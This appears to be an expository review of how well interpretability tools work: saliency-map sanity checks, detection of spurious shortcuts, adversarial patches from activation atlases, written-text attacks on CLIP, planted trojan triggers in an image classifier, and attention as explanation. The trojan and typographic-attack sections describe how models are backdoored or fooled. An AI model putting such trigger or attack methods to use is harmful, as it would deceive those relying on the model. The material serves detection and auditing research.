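Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel *A_k* is a coarse grid of activations. Let *w_k* be the gradient of the score with respect to channel *k*, averaged over all positions. Then

map(x) = ReLU(w_1·A_1 + w_2·A_2 + …)

This produces a blurry patch of colour over part of the image.

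### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random ones, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the maps after each step.

Randomizing the network's layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, even though the network could no longer classify anything. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks if the signs were ignored. When the baseline is black, the formula multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even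 if the gradient is noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. This time the guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which involves no network, makes similar pictures.

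Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation redraws the input image. In a small network with random filters, a filter is active on a patch with pixel values (1, 0) only if its first weight is positive. Its second weight is as likely to be negative as positive. When many active filters are averaged, the second weights cancel and the result points in the direction (1, 0), the same as the patch. Guided backpropagation computes roughly this average because it adds up active filters with only positive coefficients. Repeating this over all patches reproduces the image. The ordinary gradient has negative coefficients as often as positive ones, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

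With a trained network, guided backpropagation redraws only part of the image, because the filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. The parts it redraws hardly depend on the class, even though the map looks selective. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the classifier VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

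### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the test, which compares maps from trained and random networks. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only content. A random network may well respond to it, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights it, so similar maps from the two networks don't show that the method is insensitive to the network.

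They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that came from a fixed group of five classes. Guided backpropagation passes on these tasks. In the espresso example, its maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

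Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize using the randomization test to rank methods. A map of pure noise would score excellently, since it never resembles the map made before randomization. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. Lower layers still filter out what they did before, and some networks have connections that skip the randomized layer. In such a network, a faithful map should change only a little.

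Binder and colleagues also ran a causal test on the image, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measuring how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the scrambling test.

These results are compatible if one separates whether the highlighted pixels affect the output from whether the map explains the network's choice of class. Guided backpropagation marks image content that strongly activates the convolutional layers. Blurring that content will hurt almost any answer, so the pixels matter to the output. In the espresso task, the network probably learned to filter out the irrelevant object in those layers. But the experiments with random upper layers and with the panda show that, in standard classifiers, the map contains little information about why the network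 chose one class over another. Neither group of critics disputes that a map should depend on the network. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check, and Yona and Greenfeld worry that it may be too easy to pass.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Blurring or deleting pixels can produce images unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the image is strange and not because it lost important information. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, ranked the pixels of each image by their heat-map score, replaced a fixed share of the top pixels with a constant value throughout the dataset, and trained a new network on the altered images. Since the new network was trained on images with the same kind of alteration, if its accuracy falls, the replaced pixels contained information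 that the rest of the image did not. They trained five networks for each combination of heat-map method and share of pixels.

The control removes the same number of pixels at random. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than this control. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image beat it. In a comparison on small photographs in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients again did poorly.

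Because the test retrains the network, however, it measures where the information in a dataset lies better than it measures what a particular network used. Suppose a network relies entirely on a dog's ears, though the nose would have worked just as well. If someone removes the ears and retrains, the new network uses the nose and accuracy stays the same, even though the map that highlighted the ears was right about the first network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until all redundant features are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that a map's blurriness biases its score, which may account for some of Grad-CAM's advantage.

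Without retraining, the result of a causal test can depend on whether pixels are added or removed. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a crop-disease classifier and tests Grad-CAM and one other kind of heat map on it. When the researchers restored pixels to an empty image in order of importance, the prediction recovered slightly faster than with a random order (scores of 0.932 and 0.925 for the two maps, against 0.902 for random order). When they deleted the most important pixels first, the prediction weakened less than under random deletion. The highlighted region was enough for the prediction but not necessary for it, because the leaf fills most of the frame and deleting one compact region can leave diseased tissue visible elsewhere.

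### Planting the cause

An experiment with controlled training data avoids much of this uncertainty, because the researcher decides what the network has to rely on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network classified skies and forests without animals with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. They then compared 15 kinds of heat map with a mask that covered only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1.

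Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. With a second, more lenient mask, every method scored at least 0.78. But the researchers made this mask from each method's own map of the background without the animal, so a high score partly reflects consistency between the method's own maps.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a further problem. A network trained on the same pictures could also classify the animals with no background, so a correct map need not have ignored them. Their own design closes this gap. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each one a random label. Then they altered all the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. The bird now reveals nothing about the label, and a network with more than 95 percent accuracy must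 be using the alteration. The share of the map that falls on the altered region *F*,

(sum of absolute scores in F) / (sum of absolute scores in the whole image)

should be close to 1.

None of the five methods tested, which included the gradient and Grad-CAM, succeeded consistently. SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes in combination with different sets of other parts, did best. It placed 69 percent of its total attribution on regions that covered 40 percent of the image, where a random map would have placed 40 percent. The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to the opposite answer.

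A good detector must also avoid false positives. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag in the image and others to ignore it. They confirmed the difference by adding the tag to new images and checking whether the networks' predictions changed. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled a mask of the tag alone.

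| Method | Hand X-rays: network uses tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag that the network used, but it also highlighted tags that the network ignored. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the tag slightly more when the tag had no influence. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, no method scored above 0.35, even for networks that relied on the blur.

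A possible reason is that a tag is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heat maps track how visually conspicuous a feature is more than how informative it is. If so, tests with planted tags and artificial lesions make the methods look better than they are, and new benchmarks should use features that blend in. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) partly does this by placing simple shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scene is unrelated to the correct answer, so any heat-map colour on it counts as an error.

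### What people noticed

Both studies by Adebayo and Muelly's group also asked people to judge networks with the help of heat maps. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In the 2020 study, which had 54 participants, the median rating with gradient or SmoothGrad maps was 2 for the network that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a sound network. With integrated gradients, both networks got 3. Most participants said that the maps of the defective network highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. For other defects, such as wrong training labels, participants relied mostly on the network's answers rather than the maps.

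In the 2022 study, only half of the 200 participants were told about possible shortcuts. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for the defective network was 3 in both groups, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among participants who had been told about shortcuts and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores named concepts such as "hospital tag". These ratings don't show what share of people identified the planted cause.

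*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses another measure and concludes that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Even if they do, a person looking at the maps might not notice the shortcuts.

### A limit that more careful drawing cannot remove

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some maps cannot support certain conclusions about how a model behaves near an input. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, and linear if the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a rich class of functions, such as those a large network can represent. Then, for any score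 and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class produces that score and behaves that way.

For example, if a model has a single input x = 1 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients equals S(1) − S(0).

| Model | How the output moves as x goes up from 0 | Integrated gradients at x = 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starts at 0 and rises with slope 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
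| B | Starts at 0, rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, then falls with slope 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | Starts at 1, falls with slope 1 until x = 0.5, then rises with slope 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |

A and B have the same score, but a small increase in x raises one output and lowers the other. A and C behave identically near x = 1, but C has a score of zero. Someone who sees only the score can only guess which way the output will move.

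The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and here it would give the correct slopes of 1, −2 and 1. But it describes only the effect of very small changes, and covering a dog's face is a large change. Someone who can run the model can also try x = 1.1. The theorem rules out inference from the map alone, and only for sufficiently flexible models. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit for much simpler functions in which several features are correlated.

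### Verdicts

| Claim | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The map depends on what the network learned | Gradient, Grad-CAM | Confirmed |
| The same | Integrated gradients | Revised: the signs do, but the visible outline comes largely from the image |
| The map shows why the network chose this class over another | Guided backpropagation | Refuted for standard classifiers |
| The highlighted pixels are the ones this network relied on | Grad-CAM | Unresolved: it does well when researchers remove pixels and retrain, but not consistently with planted causes |
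| A highlighted tag means that the network uses the tag | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Refuted on dog photographs; weak evidence on X-rays |
| A positive score means that a small increase in the feature raises the output | Integrated gradients, SHAP | Refuted as a general rule |

Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing a heat-map method before using it to check a real model. The developer trains a similar model that has to use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds it. The results with hospital tags suggest also testing the method on a model that ignores the feature.

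## Predictions from visualizations tested on constructed images

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on the tag, but it suggests an easy experiment. A researcher can remove the tag, or paste it onto another photograph, and see whether the model's answer changes. Several groups have used edited images to test what a visualization suggested. These edits test which parts of the input affect the answer, but they don't identify the units responsible.

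### The horse tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarizes the statistics of small image patches and applies a linear rule to them. The two models recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier, so the test scores did not show that they worked differently.

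The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about 20 percent of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

If the maps are right, editing the tag should affect the Fisher vector classifier but not the network. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer barely changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse in it, but detected one after they added the tag.

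The neural network is a useful control because its results show that removing the tag did not simply spoil the photograph. The researchers' examples confirm that the other model uses the tag in those cases, but they give no rate for the whole dataset. The popular claim that it recognized horses by the tag needs revising because four in five horse photographs had no tag. When the researchers sorted the heat maps into groups, two groups centred on the tag, one on a horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other horse-show scenery.

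The same sorting procedure exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the border pixels, and for aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue. Some heat maps highlighted the padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes and missed the shortcut.

A later paper, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), revisits the horse tag with a model that produces many heat maps for one photograph. The paper treats the tag's role as confirmed because 95 percent of the maps give the tag high relevance. This shows that the highlighting is stable, but not that the model's answer depends on the tag.

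### Patches suggested by activation atlases

An activation atlas extends feature visualization from single units to combinations of units that are often active together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built such atlases in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each. They arranged these million vectors on a plane by computer so that similar ones lay close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and used feature visualization to draw an icon for each average. The result looks like a map, with regions of fur, water, fruit and text.

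They also estimated which classes each cell supports. For an activation vector *h* and the score *S* of one class,

support = h · (gradient of S with respect to h)

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the icons by the difference in their support for each class. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one icon on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale should make the network classify the photograph as "great white shark".

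The prediction held, and a larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball". A metallic icon that supported both "scuba diver" and "steam locomotive" led to a similar test on a photograph of a snorkeller. Pasting noodles next to a frying pan, which was meant to produce the answer "wok", lowered the original score less. This result also fits the atlas, where the noodle icons showed a smaller difference in support.

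Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the predicted class in about 40 percent of photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each one. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check whether it worked only by covering up the whale.

The 40 percent success rate is for patches the researchers had selected, not for hypotheses drawn from an atlas. Carter and colleagues say that some class comparisons reveal no such patches and that some icons have no effect, but they do not count these failures.

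In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the search for natural patches. They found effective patches for all nine published ImageNet examples they knew of, three of which came from the atlases. Most of their patches resembled the originals, even though they targeted a different network, so the confusions are probably not specific to InceptionV1.

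Patches worked much more often when the two classes were similar. Between classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9 percent of the patches changed the answer to the target in at least half of the photographs. Even pieces cut from real photographs of the target class did so only 10.4 percent of the time. One patch in 1,000 changed the answer from clothing to traffic objects that often. Similar pairs, such as whales and sharks or snorkellers and scuba divers, are therefore favourable cases for this kind of prediction.

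The experiments confirm that a baseball can push the network's answer towards "great white shark", but they don't show whether the stitching is the reason. A plain white ball of the same size would be a better control for that claim than random noise.

### Written labels and CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with text. Feature visualizations and the images that activated them most suggested that some of CLIP's units respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". If the model uses this unit to recognize piggy banks, writing dollar signs across a photograph of a dog should make the model classify it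 as a piggy bank.

The team wrote short texts at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The text changed 7 to 8.5 percent of the pixels. An attack succeeded only if the model's top answer became the predicted class, and photographs the model had already put in that class did not count.

| Text | Predicted answer | How the team found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
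| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying out class names | 62.2% |

The prediction that writing would change the answer was confirmed, but it came only partly from the visualizations. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the team also found effective texts such as "pizza" and "rifle" by brute force, without looking at any unit. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford had noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team discovered that the model used text to classify images. The units supplied less obvious texts such as "$$$", which the team would not have found by trying out class names.

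The written labels also don't show that the finance neuron causes the effect, since text on a photograph changes many units at once. For emotions, the team did intervene on units directly. When they raised a unit's activation while the model processed a blank image, the score for the matching emotion word went up.

*Dyslexify*, a later study of attention-based versions of CLIP, traces the effect of written text to particular attention heads in the second half of the vision model. Ablating these heads improved performance on images with misleading text by up to 22.06 percent. This result supports a claim about how such models use writing that the labelled photographs alone could not establish.

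### Texture and shape

Early visualizations of image networks showed edges and simple patterns in the early layers and parts of objects in later ones. From these, many researchers concluded that networks recognize an object by assembling its shape.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A network that relied on shape should still classify the image as a cat. A standard ResNet-50 assigned it probabilities of 63.9 percent for "Indian elephant", 26.4 percent for "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6 percent for "black swan". For a picture of elephant skin alone, the probability of "Indian elephant" was 81.4 percent. Across the experiment, the networks strongly favoured texture,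 unlike people.

They also trained the same kind of network on a stylized version of ImageNet, and it learned to rely on shape. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training data and was not fixed by the architecture.

This seemingly clear refutation of the shape hypothesis assumed that the constructed images were a fair test of shape against texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) disputes that, because the images appeared to contain much more texture than shape, including texture in the background. When the researchers replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily.

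The preference also rose with the size of the object. Texture fills an area, whereas shape is mostly a matter of the outline. For a disc of radius *r*, the ratio of the two is

πr² / 2πr = r/2

so doubling the radius doubles the amount of texture relative to outline.

A toy network shows how such an imbalance can reverse the conclusion. Suppose it scores each animal as

score = 3 × outline + 2 × skin

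where each input is 1 at full strength. This network gives more weight to shape. Now suppose that style transfer leaves the cat's outline at half strength but paints the elephant skin at full strength. "Cat" scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and "elephant" scores 2, so the network answers "elephant" and appears to prefer texture.

The alternative is to take an ordinary cat photograph and suppress one kind of information at a time. The cat's score falls from 5 to 3 without the skin texture and from 5 to 2 without the outline. The larger drop correctly shows that the outline has the larger weight.

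*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) re-tested real networks by controlled suppression and reached the conclusion in its title. Suppression methods must also be checked, because smoothing away texture can blur outlines too. The researchers ran experiments to validate their techniques and included a study of human participants.

The 2018 result still holds for those conflict images, on which the networks mostly chose the texture, but the inference from them to how networks classify ordinary photographs has not held up. A refutation can be revised in this way because it also rests on assumptions about the test. The new result does not restore the original claim. It remains unresolved whether networks assemble whole shapes, because a network could rely on small pieces of outline, such as the tip of an ear, without assembling a whole cat.

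### Finding planted triggers

In most of these cases, researchers chose which predictions to test and which to publish, but Casper and colleagues fixed the questions in advance. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, each a hidden rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that led to the answer "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole image. Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that led to "cicada".

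For each visualization tool, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from all nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
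| Patches made by retraining an image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural images that affect the network much as generated patches do | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualization of the wrong answer's output unit, smoother variant | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches optimized pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualization of ten inner units, smoother variant | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
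| TABOR, a tool for reconstructing triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Standard feature visualization of the output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Standard feature visualization of ten inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

Standard feature visualization did no better than guessing. A smoother variant, in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, tripled the score for the output unit, so the failure of one version of a method does not show that every version fails. Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of the output unit, even though the researchers had chosen the inner units that contributed most to the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network uses several units together to recognize a trigger, and that pictures of single units add distractions.

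The researchers also tested 16 heat-map methods on an easier task, locating a trigger patch in photographs that already contained one. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, and only occlusion consistently beat it. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the output changes, so it is itself a causal test.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that, in a follow-up competition, an improved image-generator method beat the record of 49 percent. Entrants also had to name four secret object triggers, this time without a list of options. The five entries got 15 of their 20 guesses right, and two entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of those two used no pictures and instead ranked words by how strongly the corresponding concepts affected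 the wrong answer's score.

Both entries with perfect scores compared the network with a trojan-free one, which an auditor may not have. The tools also started from the wrong answer that each trigger produced, whereas someone searching for an unknown fault would first have to work out which of 1,000 answers to investigate. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. Style triggers were hard to find in the competition too.

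### Why specific predictions did well or badly

The prediction that adding a baseball to a photograph will change the network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark" is hard to confirm by accident. The network has 1,000 possible labels, and simply degrading the photograph would rarely produce the predicted one. The claim about texture and shape was easier to confirm by accident because it specified neither an edit nor an effect size. Researchers had to decide what would count as a test, and their choices led to opposite conclusions.

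An experiment on the input is also a weaker test of a visualization than an experiment on a unit, because a researcher can be wrong about why a baseball resembles a shark to the network and still predict its output correctly. The baseball and dollar-sign predictions correctly identified what changes the output, but those experiments left the proposed explanations, shared detectors and finance neurons, largely untested.

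In the trigger benchmark, the tools based on image generators also had the advantage of searching for patches that change the network's answer when placed on many different photographs, so each picture has passed a causal test before anyone looks at it. Standard feature visualization only raises a unit's activation, and the viewer has to guess whether the pattern would matter in a real photograph. But people must still recognize what a patch depicts. They identified the trigger only 30 percent of the time from patches optimized pixel by pixel, which pass the same kind of causal test.

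## Attention patterns read as explanations of language models

A researcher can display the weights of an attention head in a language model as a heat map without running any further method. In 2019, researchers began to argue over whether attention weights support use claims. For example, if a model that rates film reviews puts most of its weight on the word "waste", a use claim would be that the model called the review negative because of that word.

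### What an attention weight measures

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's current vector: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key, compared with all the other keys:

α(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / [exp(q_i · k_1) + exp(q_i · k_2) + …]

The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

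o_i = α(i, 1) v_1 + α(i, 2) v_2 + …

An attention pattern shows only the weights α. The table shows the calculation for an invented head at the last word of "the film was awful". In this example, each value is a single number, and a higher output makes the model more likely to call the review negative.

| Word | Score (q · k) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
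| film | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| was | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| awful | 2 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.95 |

Setting the value of "awful" to zero lowers this head's output from 1.10 to 0.15. Doing the same for "the" lowers it only from 1.10 to 1.04, even though a heat map of the head would highlight "the".

A large value may also have little effect, because later layers may not use it. Suppose each value has a second component, equal to 10 for "the" and 0 for the other words. The head now outputs 6.4 in that component, but if every later layer multiplies it by zero, the prediction stays the same. After the first layer, the vector at "the" may also already contain information about the whole sentence, so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on the word.

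Something similar seems to happen in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, whose heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the markers that separate passages, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They also computed how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, slight changes in attention to the separators would barely affect the error.

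One interpretation is that a head attends to a separator when the head's usual function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while non-nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradient evidence is weaker than evidence from removing the separators' contribution would be, because the gradient covers only small changes to a weight.

### The dispute over explanation

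In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mainly using recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Their models had a single attention step just before the output, so the researchers could change the weights and hold everything else fixed. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction.

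Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Their average rank correlation was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on forum posts about hockey or baseball. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step, both correlations were about 0.65. Much of the disagreement probably arises because recurrent networks mix information between positions before they apply attention.

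Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's weights at random, 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when a single word had originally held much of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. The exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. When it had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change its output, probably because a few words in such notes clearly indicate the diagnosis.

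Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, the component that computes attention weights is trained together with the network's other layers, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them. Second, alternative weights are unsurprising because an average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the search has to preserve only one output number. These alternatives show that the original weights are not the only possible explanation, but the original weights may still be *an* explanation.

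Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. They first trained models with equal attention weights on every word. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, because a task that does not need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They then retrained the original model from different random starting points to see how much its attention weights normally vary. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less impressive.

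For the third test, they gave the learned weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, reasoning that arbitrary weights would not help it. Finally, they trained an adversary, a whole new model meant to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. Training minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where λ sets how hard training pushes the weights apart. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries about as accurate as the original model, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. The table gives F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1.

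| Dataset | Original model | Original design, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

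The original model's attention weights helped the simple model on every dataset, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four. So the learned weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not establish that the original model's answers depended on the weights, which Jain and Wallace had tested by changing them.

Weights may be harder to manipulate on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

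The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, which identifies why the model made its prediction, and they expected such an explanation to rule out very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished this from a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people but doesn't necessarily describe what happened inside the model. Alternative attention weights don't count against plausibility, which would have to be tested by asking people. For faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter saw value in Jain and Wallace's criterion, and they found with their own adversarial models that attention can fail it.

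The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Their experiments show that a large weight does not reliably identify a word the prediction depended on in these classifiers. The evidence better supports the claim that the weights often carry information about which words are relevant to the task.

### Heads that follow grammar

Transformers have many attention heads in many layers, so researchers usually study whole heads instead of single weights. Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple grammar tool. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with human annotations. Their baseline always picked the word at the best fixed distance, such as the next word.

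| Grammatical relation | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was") and its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

These results confirm specific response claims, such as the claim that one head links objects to their verbs. They also show the value of a baseline, because the head for nouns that modify nouns does no better than always choosing the next word. But Clark and colleagues did not remove these heads, so the accuracy scores don't show whether BERT needs them.

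Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from BERT and an English-to-French translation model without examining what the heads attended to. They removed each of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it.

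Other heads can compensate for a missing one, so this doesn't mean that the 88 heads are useless. When Michel and colleagues removed many heads together, starting with those a gradient measure ranked least important, they could remove about 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's without a noticeable loss. Removing more made performance drop sharply. The translation model depended most on the heads that carry information from the source sentence to the translation. In the last layer, keeping only the best of these 16 heads lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

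Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, combined labelling with removal. They gave three labels to encoder heads in translation models: positional heads attend to a neighbouring word at least 90 percent of the time, syntactic heads follow a grammatical relation clearly better than a fixed-distance baseline, and one head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. They then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

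prediction error + λ × (expected number of open gates)

Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. Closing 38 of the 48 encoder gates in an English-to-Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU points. Positional and syntactic heads were removed last. In a model trained on film subtitles, all the labelled functions, including attention to rare words, were still present when 17 heads remained. Most of the heads that the model could do without had no label.

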